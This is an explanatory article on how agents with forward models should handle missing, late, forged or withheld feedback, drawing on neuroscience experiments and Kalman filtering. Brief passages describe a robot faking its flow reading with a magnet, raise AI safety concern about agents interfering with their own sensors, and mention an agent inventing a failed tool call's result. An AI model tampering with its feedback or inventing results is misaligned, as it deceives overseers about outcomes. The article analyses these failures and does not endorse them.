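# How agents with learned forward models should treat missing feedback about their own actions

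## What does it mean for an agent to miss feedback about its own actions?

A forward model is a learned model that predicts the next state or sensation from the current state and an action. Animals and people appear to have such models, and engineers build them into robots and software agents. An agent with a forward model normally compares each prediction with what it then senses, and uses the difference to correct both its picture of the world and the model itself. Feedback is missing when the agent gets no usable observation of the outcome, because it has no sensor or because the sensor is broken, late or switched off. A related problem is feedback that the outcome did not produce. How an agent should handle these situations matters in several fields. Neuroscientists have long studied how the brain checks sensations against motor commands, statisticians have a theory of missing data, and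 AI safety researchers worry about agents that gain by interfering with their own sensors.

Suppose a robot turns a valve in a sealed room that nobody can see into. The robot has no camera on the pipe, so it relies on a downstream sensor, which measures flow in litres per minute, to learn whether the turn worked. The robot sends a command to its wrist motor, the wrist turns, and if the valve opened, the sensor reading should soon be well above zero.

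### Commands, copies and predictions

Any movement an animal makes changes what it senses. When it turns its head, the whole image sweeps across its retina, much as it would if the scene moved. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) called sensory input caused by the animal's own action reafference, and input from any other cause exafference. They proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each outgoing command, the efference copy, and uses it to subtract the reafference, so that only exafference goes on to perception.

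Their best-known evidence came from flies. A fly turns by reflex to follow a moving scene, which keeps its view steady, yet this reflex does not oppose the fly's voluntary turns. *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts how the two researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed leftward and rightward visual motion. Once the fly began to move in either direction, it kept circling. This makes sense if the nervous system subtracts the expected image motion from the actual motion. If it merely switched the reflex off during movement, the reversed image would have had no effect. Suppose a right turn normally shifts the image 10 units leftward. The nervous system subtracts the expected 10 units from the actual 10, leaving zero. With the head inverted, the image shifts 10 units rightward instead, leaving a difference of 20 units rightward. The reflex follows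 that apparent motion, so the fly turns further right. In a review of his own investigations, Mittelstaedt argues that an efference copy similarly keeps visual direction constant in people while the eyes turn in the head.

Roger Sperry, working on fish with inverted vision, independently reached a similar idea in the same year and named the signal corollary discharge. The two terms are now near synonyms. According to *A primer on corollary discharges*, they differ in that early accounts described the efference copy as a literal duplicate of the motor command.

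A literal copy of a command can't be subtracted from a sensation. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, points out that the two are incommensurable. The command for an eye movement concerns the contraction of at least three pairs of muscles, while its result is a shift in signals across the retina. The forward model must first turn the command into an expected sensation. Likewise, the valve robot's command is in degrees of rotation, but its sensor measures litres per minute. Once the forward model has converted the command into an expected flow, the robot can compute a prediction error, which is the observation that arrived minus the one predicted.

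When reafference is weaker than predicted, people can mistake a fault in the body for a change in the world. Hoffmann describes patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that reduces feedback from the muscles. When they press a hand against a wall, the wall seems to give way a little. Hoffmann also describes an experiment in which the physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and told them to look to the right. Their eyes did not move, but they saw the whole scene jump to the right. These errors occur because the comparison between predicted and actual reafference has no separate way to record a fault in the body. Kornmüller's participants still received a retinal image, however, and its lack of movement was an observation, just as a reading of 0 litres per minute is an observation and not a missing reading.

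A forward model is useful even when every sensor works, because nerves are slow. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* (Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that a visual signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and 80 to reach the parietal cortex. A rapid eye movement typically takes less than 50 milliseconds, so it can be over before any visual signal about it reaches the parietal cortex. In this sense, every agent spends part of its time without feedback. A controller that relies on delayed signals tends to overshoot and oscillate. The forward model avoids this by estimating the present state from the last known state and the efference copy.

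### The evidence from tickling

Touch allows a finer test of the comparison between predicted and actual sensation, because experimenters can vary the mismatch in small steps. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move one robot arm with the left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement on the right palm. People rated this self-produced touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone. When the experimenters delayed the touch or altered its direction, tickliness rose with the delay and with the change of direction. The researchers proposed that tickliness rises in proportion to the prediction error, so that a delayed or redirected result of one's own movement feels more like somebody else's touch.

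People can also learn to expect the delay. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants felt one touch with no delay and one that came 150 milliseconds late, then picked the more ticklish. After exposure to the 150-millisecond delay, they picked the late touch less often, apparently because their prediction had shifted to fit the delay.

Self-touch almost certainly feels weaker than touch from someone else. Kilteni (2025), in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, cites a figure of 315 people out of 322. It is less certain that prediction explains why people cannot make themselves laugh by tickling. Kilteni calls this the consensus view but notes that the brain-imaging studies used taps or light strokes, not the forceful tickling that produces laughter. People who try to tickle their own armpits also tend to feel no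 tickle, and it is not obvious how a graded prediction error would produce an all-or-nothing result. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* challenges the prediction account more directly. Its participants touched themselves while another person tickled them, and the other person's tickling felt weaker too. A precise prediction of one's own touch should not cancel a stranger's, so this result favours a general inhibition. But general inhibition alone would not easily explain why a lag of a fraction of a second matters, or why practice with the lag changes its effect. Prediction of timing probably plays a role, perhaps alongside a cruder damping of touch.

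### States, beliefs and the symbol ⊥

In the valve case, let s be the state of the world, which includes whether the valve is open and whether the pipe is clear. Let a be the action (the command to the wrist) and o the observation (the number from the flow sensor). The forward model is p(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and the action. When no observation arrives, o = ⊥, a symbol computer scientists use for an undefined value.

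The robot only has readings of the state s, and different states can give the same reading. For example, a stuck valve and a blocked pipe both give 0. This is partial observability, which means that what the agent senses doesn't determine the state of the world. The agent therefore needs a belief state, b(s), which assigns a probability to each possible state. Tanaka and colleagues describe the brain's knowledge of its own body in the same terms. The body's state is hidden, and the best estimate is a weighted sum of the forward model's prediction and the incoming sensation, with more weight on whichever is more accurate.

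Suppose the pipe is clear, the valve starts shut, and turning it has worked nine times in ten. After the command and before any reading, b(open) = 0.9. If an open valve passes 10 litres per minute, the expected reading is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A reading of 10 gives a prediction error of +1, and a reading of 0 gives −9. If the reading is missing (⊥), there is no prediction error, because there is nothing to compare with the expected reading. This differs from an error of zero, which would mean the reading matched the prediction exactly. Software that stores missing readings as 0 will wrongly compute an error of −9.

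Machine learning researchers usually call a learned forward model a world model. It is typically a neural network trained on records of actions and what followed them. Like the brain's predictor, it takes an estimate of the present state and an action, and predicts the result. The efference copy is easy to supply, since a program can send the same command to the motor and the model. Robots can also learn to predict touch. *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* mentions a preliminary study by Stiehler and Hafner in which a predictive model learned the sensory consequences of touch in an artificial system.

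The same structure appears in agents that act only in software. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that simulates environments such as a computer terminal, so that another agent can practise there. Each action produces a new state and an observation, which may reveal only part of the change. For example, deleting the file report.txt may print nothing informative, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail. A simulator that tracked only the visible text could miss this, so the system keeps a separate record of the state and updates it after each action. It treats anything missing from the record as unknown, not as absent. The valve example calls for the same approach, because turning the valve changes the room whether or not a reading follows.

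### Five ways to lose the reading

In the simplest case, the room has no flow sensor. The robot gets ⊥ every time it turns the valve and can expect to, so it must rely on its forward model alone. If the valve has become stiffer since the model was trained, the robot will never get feedback that would correct the model.

A lost reading is a gap in a channel that usually works. For example, the sensor measured the flow, but the radio link dropped the message. The robot can often recover the missing value from the readings before and after it. Whether the loss is also evidence about the valve depends on its cause. Radio interference is unrelated to the valve, but if a jet of water from the open valve shorted the sensor, the missing reading suggests that the valve opened.

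When a reading arrives late, the robot may attach it to the wrong action. Suppose the robot opens the valve at noon, shuts it ten seconds later, and two seconds after that receives a reading of 10. If the robot treats the reading as current, it will conclude that the valve failed to shut. If it uses the correct time stamp, it will conclude that the valve opened at noon, and it will still have ⊥ for the second turn. A forward model can learn a constant lag, as the tickling experiment suggests, but an erratic lag is much harder to learn.

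A forged reading arrives as an ordinary value instead of ⊥. For example, if someone replays yesterday's log into the data line, or the robot holds a magnet against the sensor, the robot can receive the number 10 while the valve is shut. It compares that number with its prediction as usual and finds a good match. Forgery can therefore do more damage than a missing reading, which leaves the robot's uncertainty unchanged.

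The last case is a withheld reading. An operator outside the room can see the flow on a panel but has decided not to pass it to the robot, perhaps to see how the robot behaves when it cannot check the result. To the robot, this may look exactly like a lost message, but here the outcome is on record and the operator is withholding it on purpose.

### What to believe, what to learn and what to value

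In each case, the robot faces three separate problems. It must form a belief, b(s), about whether the valve is open now. It must decide whether to revise p(s′|s, a), its model of what turning the valve does. Finally, the robot or whoever trains it must assign a value to the turn. That value depends on whether the goal is an open valve or a high reading.

Even with perfect feedback, an agent can miss its target without making a prediction error. If the pump is weak, the robot may have a target of 10 litres per minute but predict 6 and get 6. It misses the target by 4, but the model needs no change because its prediction was exact. Tanaka and colleagues describe an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer which suggests that human motor learning also depends on prediction error rather than success. A cursor on a screen moved in a direction rotated counter-clockwise from the hand's. The experimenters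 told participants about the rotation and had them aim at a neighbouring target, clockwise of the real one, to cancel it. At first the cursor landed on the real target, but this was not where the participants had aimed, so a prediction error remained. Their movements kept adapting to that error, and they began to miss the real target.

When a reading is lost for reasons unrelated to the valve, the robot's belief that the turn worked can stay at 0.9, and the robot has no reason to change its model. The lost reading doesn't affect whether the water flows. But a training program that computes reward from the sensor and enters 0 for ⊥ will teach the robot that the turn was worthless, even though the robot believes it very probably worked. The magnet can cause the opposite mistake. The robot may correctly learn that magnets raise readings, but it should not conclude that they open valves. Whether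 it has any reason to pick up the magnet again depends on whether it values high readings or open valves.

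## How do people and animals act when they cannot sense the result?

A robot that has lost its flow reading can still turn valves and use its forward model to predict the result. Animals and people also rely on prediction for short stretches of many movements, and a few patients have to do so all the time. Researchers have also removed feedback experimentally by blindfolding people, numbing their fingers, disturbing the brain with magnetic pulses, or rigging a display so that it never shows a mistake.

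### Eyes and arms without feedback

Vision is too slow to steer a saccade, the rapid jump of the eyes from one point to another. Popa and Ebner (2019) point out in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* that the brain also gets no usable feedback from the eye muscles during the jump. The commands that launch a saccade vary, and so does the eyes' speed, but the brain compensates and the eyes still land on the target. It also compensates when a blink disturbs the movement. People with disorders of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lose some of this accuracy.

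*Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades* describes how a single magnetic pulse to the head disrupts a saccade midway, and how the eyes recover within the same movement. This correction comes before any feedback, so it must originate inside the brain, probably in a circuit that monitors outgoing commands. Such corrections are easier for eyes than for arms. Nothing pushes against the eyeball and its weight doesn't change, so the same command nearly always produces the same rotation. An arm lifts things and bumps into them, so its commands are a poorer guide to its position.

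Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008), in *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, studied JD, a patient who had lost much of her proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. She could still reach accurately for a target she had seen, even when she could not see her hand. They then had her reach without vision in two stages, first to a landmark and then to the target. She reached the target accurately when she had moved her own hand to the landmark, but was severely impaired when her hand had been moved there passively, without any command from her.

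JD's hand started the second stage from the landmark in both versions, and her proprioception was equally poor in both. Only the active version gave her an efference copy, from which a forward model could estimate where her hand had gone. Prediction is therefore the natural explanation. But JD is one patient, and she may have come to rely on her own commands more than healthy people do.

*Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by briefly disturbing prediction in healthy people. The experimenters used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which magnetic pulses interfere with brain activity beneath a coil. Participants moved their right hand steadily to the right, with goggles blocking their view, until a sound told them to reach quickly up and to the left for a target they had seen earlier. To aim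 well, they had to know where the moving hand was at that moment. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters delivered three pulses over the right side of the cerebellum, 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds after the sound, while participants were preparing to reach.

The pulses rotated the initial direction of the reach by about 5 degrees clockwise, the error people would make if they aimed from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. A hand moving at 30 centimetres per second, for example, travels about 4 centimetres in that time. Estimates of the delay in using vision to correct a movement range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, so a lag of 138 milliseconds is roughly what we would expect if the brain lost its forward model and relied on delayed sensation.

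TMS is loud and can be uncomfortable, so some loss of accuracy was likely wherever the pulses were applied. Pulses to the neck, the motor cortex and the parietal cortex all made the reaches less accurate, as did startling clicks, but they added only 1.07 to 1.23 centimetres of error, against 1.71 for the cerebellum. Two other results are harder to explain by general disruption. When people moved leftward before the sound, the cerebellar pulses rotated the reach the other way, as would happen if the brain planned the reach from an out-of-date hand position. When the hand was still before the sound, so that an old estimate of its position would still be correct, the added error fell to the level of the control conditions. The experiment links the cerebellum causally to tracking a moving arm, but it doesn't show how the cerebellum does this, because the pulses might interrupt the processing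 of incoming sensation as well as prediction.

In these studies people relied on prediction for a moment, or had some feeling left. Galán and Baker (2015), in *Deafferented controllers*, simulated a forearm that had to rely on prediction for a whole reach. Deafferented means cut off from the body's sensory signals. Their controller chose each command according to its estimate of the arm's state, and revised that estimate by the rule

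dx̂ = (Ax̂ + Bu) dt + K (dy − Cx̂ dt)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the command and y is the sensory feedback. The first term is the forward model's prediction from the current estimate and the efference copy. The matrix A describes how the arm moves by itself, and B describes how it responds to a command. The term after K is the prediction error, where C converts the estimated state into an expected sensation. The gain K determines how far this error shifts the estimate. Galán and Baker deafferented the controller by setting K to zero, so it estimated the state from the prediction alone.

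Galán and Baker ran 20 reaches towards a target 50 centimetres away. The intact controller's commands varied from one reach to the next, and the arm reached the target. With K at zero, the commands were almost identical each time, but the arm's position became more variable as the reach went on. Random disturbances moved the arm, and the efference copy did not include them, so the errors accumulated. Any agent's uncertainty grows in this way while no observations arrive. They note that patients with sensory nerve disease show the same pattern when they reach without sight.

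In this simulation, the same matrices A and B governed both the arm and the controller's predictions. The forward model therefore exactly matched the arm's dynamics, and all the error came from noise. If a person's forward model were slightly wrong, for example because the arm had grown tired, their movements would also drift consistently to one side.

### Where prediction falls short

Losing sensory feedback impairs grasping more than reaching. In 2003, Augurelle and colleagues anaesthetised the fingertips of ten people, and seven of them dropped an object that nobody would normally drop. A grip has to suit the object's weight and slipperiness, and a copy of the motor command contains no information about either.

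Prediction seems to make up for some of the missing feedback. *Selective deficits of grip force control* (2003) reports on patients with reduced feeling in their fingers. When they lifted an object, they squeezed hardest when its acceleration peaked and it was most likely to slip, so their timing was predictive. But they squeezed harder than healthy people, both at peak force and while just holding the object. The researchers concluded that the brain can time the grip without much feedback from the fingers but needs that feedback to avoid squeezing harder than necessary.

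The damage may be greater when all feeling is gone. *How predictive is grip force control* compares three healthy people with G.L., who had long lived without such sensation, as they moved a hand-held object up and down and from side to side. The researchers concluded that predictive grip control itself requires intact feedback. Witney, Wing and colleagues similarly argue in a review that touch is essential for both acquiring and maintaining predictive grip control. On this view, a forward model can cover a short gap in sensation but gradually becomes unreliable in a long one, as the valve robot's model does when the valve stiffens and no reading shows the change.

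People with numb fingers do not always drop what they lift. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, participants lifted a 665-gram device without dropping it, and their grip force was much the same as before the anaesthetic, even when every finger involved was numb. Earlier studies had used lighter objects, of 50 to 400 grams, and a pinch between two digits. The researchers suggest that sensation from the rest of the hand and the forearm may have helped. Vision can help too. *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* reports that people who moved pegs with numb fingers changed how they coordinated their eyes and hands. Because people with numb fingers will use whatever other feedback they have, a successful grasp is weak evidence for prediction. A dropped object shows only that prediction and the remaining senses together were not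 enough.

Darling, Wall and colleagues (2018) challenged forward models more directly in *Pointing to One's Moving Hand*. Nineteen people moved their left hand in one of 13 directions and, while it was still moving, tried to touch its index fingertip with their right index fingertip. They did this with their eyes open, then blindfolded, and also blindfolded while an experimenter moved the left hand. If the brain combines sensation with a prediction from the efference copy, people should find the hand more accurately when they move it themselves, and undershoot when somebody else moves it.

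Darling and colleagues found no such difference. Blindfolded participants were equally accurate and consistent whether they moved the left hand or the experimenter did. Seeing the hand improved their accuracy by only about 2 millimetres. The sensors on the fingernails were on average less than 2 centimetres apart when the fingers met, which was close to the minimum, since they were about 1.7 centimetres apart even when people carefully placed their fingertips together. The researchers concluded that forward models add nothing to what sensation tells people about where their own hand is, and they doubted that the brain has such models at all.

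The finding counts against the claim that prediction makes a large difference to everyday proprioception. It is weaker evidence against forward models in general, because the participants' sensation was so good. If sensation alone locates the hand with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres and prediction alone with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, the best combination, which weights each by the inverse of its variance, has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/25 + 1/400), or about 4.9 millimetres. That improvement would be too small to notice in an experiment of this kind. The evidence is also weaker because people can extrapolate a smooth passive movement from how it begins, even without an efference copy. Whether the movement was active or passive made a large difference for JD, whose sensation was poor.

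However, the cerebellar pulses caused reaching errors in Miall and colleagues' participants even though they had normal proprioception. This may be because they had to start a fast reach immediately while the hand was already moving, whereas Darling and colleagues' participants could use the latest sensation as their two hands slowed down and met. Prediction probably matters most when sensation is poor or arrives too late.

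### Learning when no error appears

A forward model also has to stay accurate from one movement to the next. Researchers study this by teaching people to correct for a disturbance, such as a robot handle that pushes the hand sideways or a screen that rotates the path of a cursor, and then measuring how long the correction lasts. In an error-clamp experiment, the person observes no error whatever they do, because the robot holds the hand in a straight channel to the target or the cursor travels straight to the target wherever the hand goes. A clamped cursor is forged feedback, because the hand's path did not produce what the screen shows. If the cursor is turned off, the visual feedback is missing rather than forged. In a washout, the experimenter removes the disturbance and shows the true path, so the old correction now causes visible errors.

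Bao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared these conditions in *The decay and consolidation of effector-independent motor memories*. Participants learned to correct for a 30-degree rotation of the cursor with their left arm. After a period of washout, rest, clamped trials or trials without a cursor, they faced the same rotation with their right arm. The table compares their right-arm performance with that of newcomers to the rotation, whose first error averaged 32.8 degrees.

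| Between the two arms | Decay rate (higher is faster) | First error with the right arm | Later learning with the right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washout, 200 trials | 0.46 | 31.9° | Faster than newcomers |
| Rest, 14 minutes | Not measured | 18.4° | Smaller errors than newcomers |
| Clamped cursor | 0.10 | No better than newcomers | No faster than newcomers |
| No cursor | 0.15 | No better than newcomers | No faster than newcomers |

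Without visible errors, the correction faded at between a fifth and a third of the washout rate, and the left arm eventually returned to roughly its original behaviour. Surprisingly, washout removed the correction fastest but left something behind that helped the right arm relearn, whereas clamped or missing feedback left no detectable benefit. Rest preserved the correction best, so moving without useful feedback is evidently different from not moving at all. When participants waited six hours after learning, without sleeping, before they did the clamped trials, the right arm again learned faster than a newcomer's, apparently because the brain had stabilised the memory in the meantime.

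Nobody has settled why a correction decays during clamped trials. It may fade because no error maintains it, or the clamp itself may create an error. Lago-Rodriguez and Miall (2016) tested the second possibility in *Online Visual Feedback during Error-Free Channel Trials Leads to Active Unlearning*, with 45 participants in three groups of 15. A robot handle pushed the hand sideways during short reaches, with a force that grew with the hand's speed (6 newtons at 0.4 metres per second). In the clamped trials, the robot held the hand in a straight channel, and the researchers measured how hard people still pushed against the channel wall to resist a force that was no longer there.

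During the clamped trials, one group saw a cursor move straight to the target. Another saw an arc that grew with the distance covered but did not show direction. The third saw a false path that curved up to a centimetre to the left. All three had learned the original correction about equally well. The push against the wall declined faster and further with the straight cursor than with the arc. Exaggerating the error with the false path also increased the decline.

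Lago-Rodriguez and Miall attribute the faster decline to prediction error. After training, people expect their hand to follow a particular path, and a perfectly straight cursor differs from that path even though it hits the target. The correction also declined in the group that saw only the arc. That could be forgetting, but these participants could still feel their hand's straight path, so the experiment did not completely remove prediction error. Bao and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between a clamped cursor and no cursor. However, their task rotated the display instead of pushing the hand, and their participants' hands were free to move, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. It remains uncertain how much of the decay is active unlearning.

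A third explanation is that people keep the correction but come to doubt that it applies. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* (Berniker and Kording, 2011) presents a model of this idea with two estimated rotations, one for the body and one for the world. The body's rotation always matters, but the world's matters only when a disturbance is present, much as the weight of a coffee cup matters only while one is holding it. The model represents this with a relevance variable, λ, which is 1 if the world's rotation applies and 0 if it doesn't. It computes the probability that λ = 1 from each movement and multiplies the estimated world rotation by this probability when planning the next movement.

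During ordinary training the evidence for relevance is strong, because the cursor ends up far from where the body's rotation alone would put it. In a washout it ends up close to that position, so the probability of relevance falls. The model then stops using the world estimate but keeps it, so it relearns quickly when the rotation returns. In an error clamp the cursor looks the same whether or not a disturbance is present. Berniker and Kording represent this by fixing the likelihood of relevance at 0.5, and they note that withholding the evidence would also make the probability drift towards 0.5. If the estimated world rotation is 20 degrees, the model then corrects for only 10.

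The model gives a sensible explanation of why behaviour changes when feedback carries no information, even though nothing has shown the old correction to be wrong. It predicts the relearning that Bao and colleagues found after washout, but it also implies that a stored estimate should have helped after clamped trials, and they found no such benefit in the other arm. The model does not fully protect the estimate from change at a relevance of 0.5, which may explain some of the loss. Berniker and Kording also tuned three of the model's parameters by hand to match earlier data, so its fit shows only that the brain could work this way.

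### Paralysed patients who believe they have moved

Galán and Baker also simulated a controller that had lost its outgoing connection as well as its feedback. Its commands never reached the arm, but it kept issuing them in an orderly sequence because its estimate came entirely from the forward model. The equation above implies that this estimate would move towards the target while the arm stayed still.

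Something similar seems to happen in anosognosia for hemiplegia. People with this condition, which usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain, are paralysed on the left side but do not recognise it. When a doctor asks them to raise the left arm, some report that they are raising it while it lies still. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (Preston and Newport, 2014) describes an explanation shared by theories of this type. According to this explanation, the patient still intends to move, the brain produces an efference copy, and the forward model predicts the movement. The arm's failure to move should cause a large prediction error, but that error never reaches awareness, so the patient experiences the predicted movement.

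Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015), in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, similarly attribute the false belief to normal intentions whose predictions the brain cannot check against sensation. However, the patients still get some feedback, since they can often see the arm. In the equation, this is as if K were close to zero while y still arrived.

Healthy people show a mild form of the same influence. When people press a key that causes a tone, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they really are. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes an experiment in which people perceived the press as later than it was when a tone was very likely, even if no tone came. Moore argues that the feeling of control draws on both prediction and actual outcomes, and that the more reliable source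 has more influence. In healthy people, a clear view of a motionless arm would normally override the prediction that it moved.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether the patients' own intention causes the illusion. They used a rubber hand to give patients false visual feedback about the paralysed arm, both when the patients planned to move the arm themselves and when they expected somebody else to move it. According to *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021), patients had the illusion of moving only when they had planned the movement themselves. Poor eyesight or inattention to the left should have misled them in both situations. As with JD, it mattered whether the person had issued a command.

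A patient's report could still be made up to answer the doctor's question. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reviews experiments that measured the healthy hand instead of asking for a report. When people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become oval, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. Patients with anosognosia drew lines with the right hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed left. Their lines became oval, although the left hand did not move. In another experiment, patients reached for a near, large target with the healthy hand while intending to reach for a far, small one with the paralysed hand. The healthy hand slowed down, as it does when both hands really move. Patients who were paralysed but aware of it showed neither effect.

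These results are evidence that patients experience the illusion rather than just report it, since they are unlikely to distort their drawing on purpose. They also support the claim that patients still plan the movement. They don't show how the check on the prediction fails, because the interference arises during planning and occurs even when healthy people only imagine the movement. Garbarini and Pia caution that not all patients with anosognosia experience illusory movements, and suspect that only those who do would show the interference.

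Researchers disagree about why the prediction error goes unnoticed. One suggestion is that patients ignore it because of neglect, a loss of attention to the left side that often accompanies anosognosia. But either condition can occur without the other. Another suggestion is that the stroke destroyed the mechanism that compares prediction with sensation. Preston and Newport object that awareness commonly returns within a few weeks, which would be odd if the mechanism were gone.

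They favour a third explanation, in which the comparison still works but the error has to be much larger than usual before the person becomes aware of it. Their main clinical evidence comes from a patient, GG, who was unaware of mistakes in his healthy right arm as well. When the experimenters shifted what he saw of his reaches, he made crude corrections, so his brain must have registered some of the error. Yet he never noticed the shift or his corrections.

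Preston and Newport then tried to raise the threshold in 22 healthy people. They had the participants make 80 reaches while the cursor deviated at random by up to 10 degrees to either side. Afterwards the participants judged whether a cursor showed their own movement or one that the computer had altered. They accepted 69 per cent of the movements as their own, compared with 63 per cent after training with an accurate cursor, and their aim was no worse. So unreliable feedback can make people more tolerant of errors. But a shift of six percentage points is much milder than failing to notice that an arm is paralysed, and the experiment can't show that strokes raise the threshold in the same way.

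Failing to notice the error may be only part of the problem. Kirsch and colleagues studied 26 stroke patients with left-sided paralysis, 11 with anosognosia and 15 without. The patients rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves or buttoning a shirt. They then tried the task, rated how well they had done it, and rated again how well they could do it. They did this once with the objects on their left and once with the objects on their right.

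Before trying, patients with anosognosia greatly overrated their ability. Afterwards, most of them recognised that they had failed, whether the objects had been on the left or the right. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which patients simply cannot compare what they expected with feedback. When they estimated their ability again, their estimates stayed close to the failure they had just reported if the objects had been on the right, but rose again if the objects had been on the left. After the left-side attempts, they had noticed the failure but had not fully revised their belief about what they could do.

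Kirsch and colleagues modelled the last rating as

new belief = old belief + w × (rating of the attempt − old belief)

where w is the weight a patient gives to the evidence. Suppose a patient first rates the ability at 8 and then rates the failed attempt at 2. With w = 1 the new belief is 2, and with w = 0.5 it is 5. In one version of the model, w depended on how confident patients said they were in each rating. In the other, it was 1/(1 + ν), where ν measures the severity of their neglect. On the left side the version based on neglect came closer to the patients' answers. Neglect may therefore contribute by reducing how much patients learn from a failure, even when they can see it. With only 11 patients and one task on each side, the comparison between the two versions is tentative, but it suggests that treatment should test whether a patient still remembers the paralysis after the demonstration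 is over.

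## What should an agent believe when no observation arrives?

An agent's uncertainty should grow while it has no feedback, as the errors of Galán and Baker's simulated forearm did. If the forward model is right, an estimation method called the Kalman filter calculates how fast the uncertainty should grow. We assume for now that the model is right and that readings go missing by chance, so a missing reading is no evidence about the outcome.

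### Predicting without correcting

The filter alternates between a prediction step and a correction step, which match the two terms of Galán and Baker's equation. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) illustrates prediction with an aeroplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago and has been heading west, so it is probably now around Wuhan. A radar reading would then allow a correction.

For a worked example, suppose the pressure in the valve robot's pipe is x units away from normal. Each minute this deviation grows by a fifth and receives a random disturbance:

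x′ = 1.2x + noise

The disturbance and the noise in the robot's pressure sensor each have a variance of 1. If both follow a bell curve, the robot's belief state is a bell curve too. Two numbers describe it: the estimate x̂ and the variance P, which is the expected squared error of x̂. The robot starts with P = 1.

In the predict step, x̂ becomes 1.2x̂ and P becomes 1.44P + 1. The old error grows by a factor of 1.2, so its variance grows by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, and the disturbance adds 1. If the robot also turned the valve, the forward model would use the efference copy to shift x̂, but P would still become 1.44P + 1 if the valve responded exactly as predicted.

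In the correct step, the robot compares the reading y with its prediction:

K = P / (P + 1)
new estimate = x̂ + K(y − x̂)
new variance = (1 − K)P

The 1 in the first line is the variance of the sensor noise. After the first prediction P is 2.44, so K is about 0.71. The robot moves its estimate 71 per cent of the way towards the reading, and the estimate's variance falls to 0.71. With a reading every minute, the variance after each correction settles at about 0.66.

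If no reading arrives, the robot should predict and skip the correction. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, derived this rule by replacing the missing reading with a dummy whose noise variance grows towards infinity. K then shrinks to zero, so the dummy doesn't change the estimate. They also showed that no estimator given the same readings and the same record of which ones arrived has a smaller expected squared error. The robot doesn't need to know how often the link fails, because the rule depends only on whether the current reading arrived.

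In the example, four missing readings in a row raise the variance from 1 to 11.80. The robot's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is then about 3.4 units, compared with 0.8 when every reading arrives.

### Counting a prediction as a reading

Software often expects a value in every slot, and the forward model's prediction is an obvious substitute for a missing reading. Using it is harmless if it gets no weight. If the robot treats it as a real sensor reading, the prediction error is zero, so the estimate doesn't move. The variance still shrinks, because the formula for the new variance doesn't depend on the reading y.

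| Minutes without a reading | Variance if the robot only predicts | Variance if it counts its prediction as a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 11.80 | 0.66 |

The last column matches exactly what the robot would report if its sensor had worked throughout. After four minutes, both versions of the robot have the same estimate and the same actual error. The second version's 95 per cent interval would extend about 1.6 units either side of its estimate, but it would contain the true pressure only about 36 per cent of the time. A language-model agent that invents the result of a failed tool call and then relies on it makes a similar mistake.

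False confidence also makes the robot slower to correct itself. If a real reading arrives in the fifth minute, the robot that only predicted will move its estimate 95 per cent of the way towards it, whereas the robot that treated its predictions as readings will move its estimate 66 per cent. The regular disturbance limits the harm here because it keeps adding uncertainty. For a quantity that never changes, each imputed reading would count as fresh evidence for the old estimate. After 98 of them, the first real reading would get a weight of 1 per cent instead of 50.

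Groups of robots can make this mistake without imputing anything, by passing the same information back and forth. A robot normally combines two independent estimates by adding their precisions (1 divided by the variance), as with sensation and prediction in the pointing example. Two estimates that each have a variance of 1 then give a combined variance of 1/2. But if the second is a copy of the first that has come back through another robot, the combined variance should still be 1. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) points out that the resulting overconfidence makes it harder for later information to correct the estimate, and Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in such groups. Covariance intersection, which Graf recommends when the dependence is unknown, multiplies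 the two precisions by weights that sum to one before adding them, so combining two copies of the same estimate leaves the variance unchanged.

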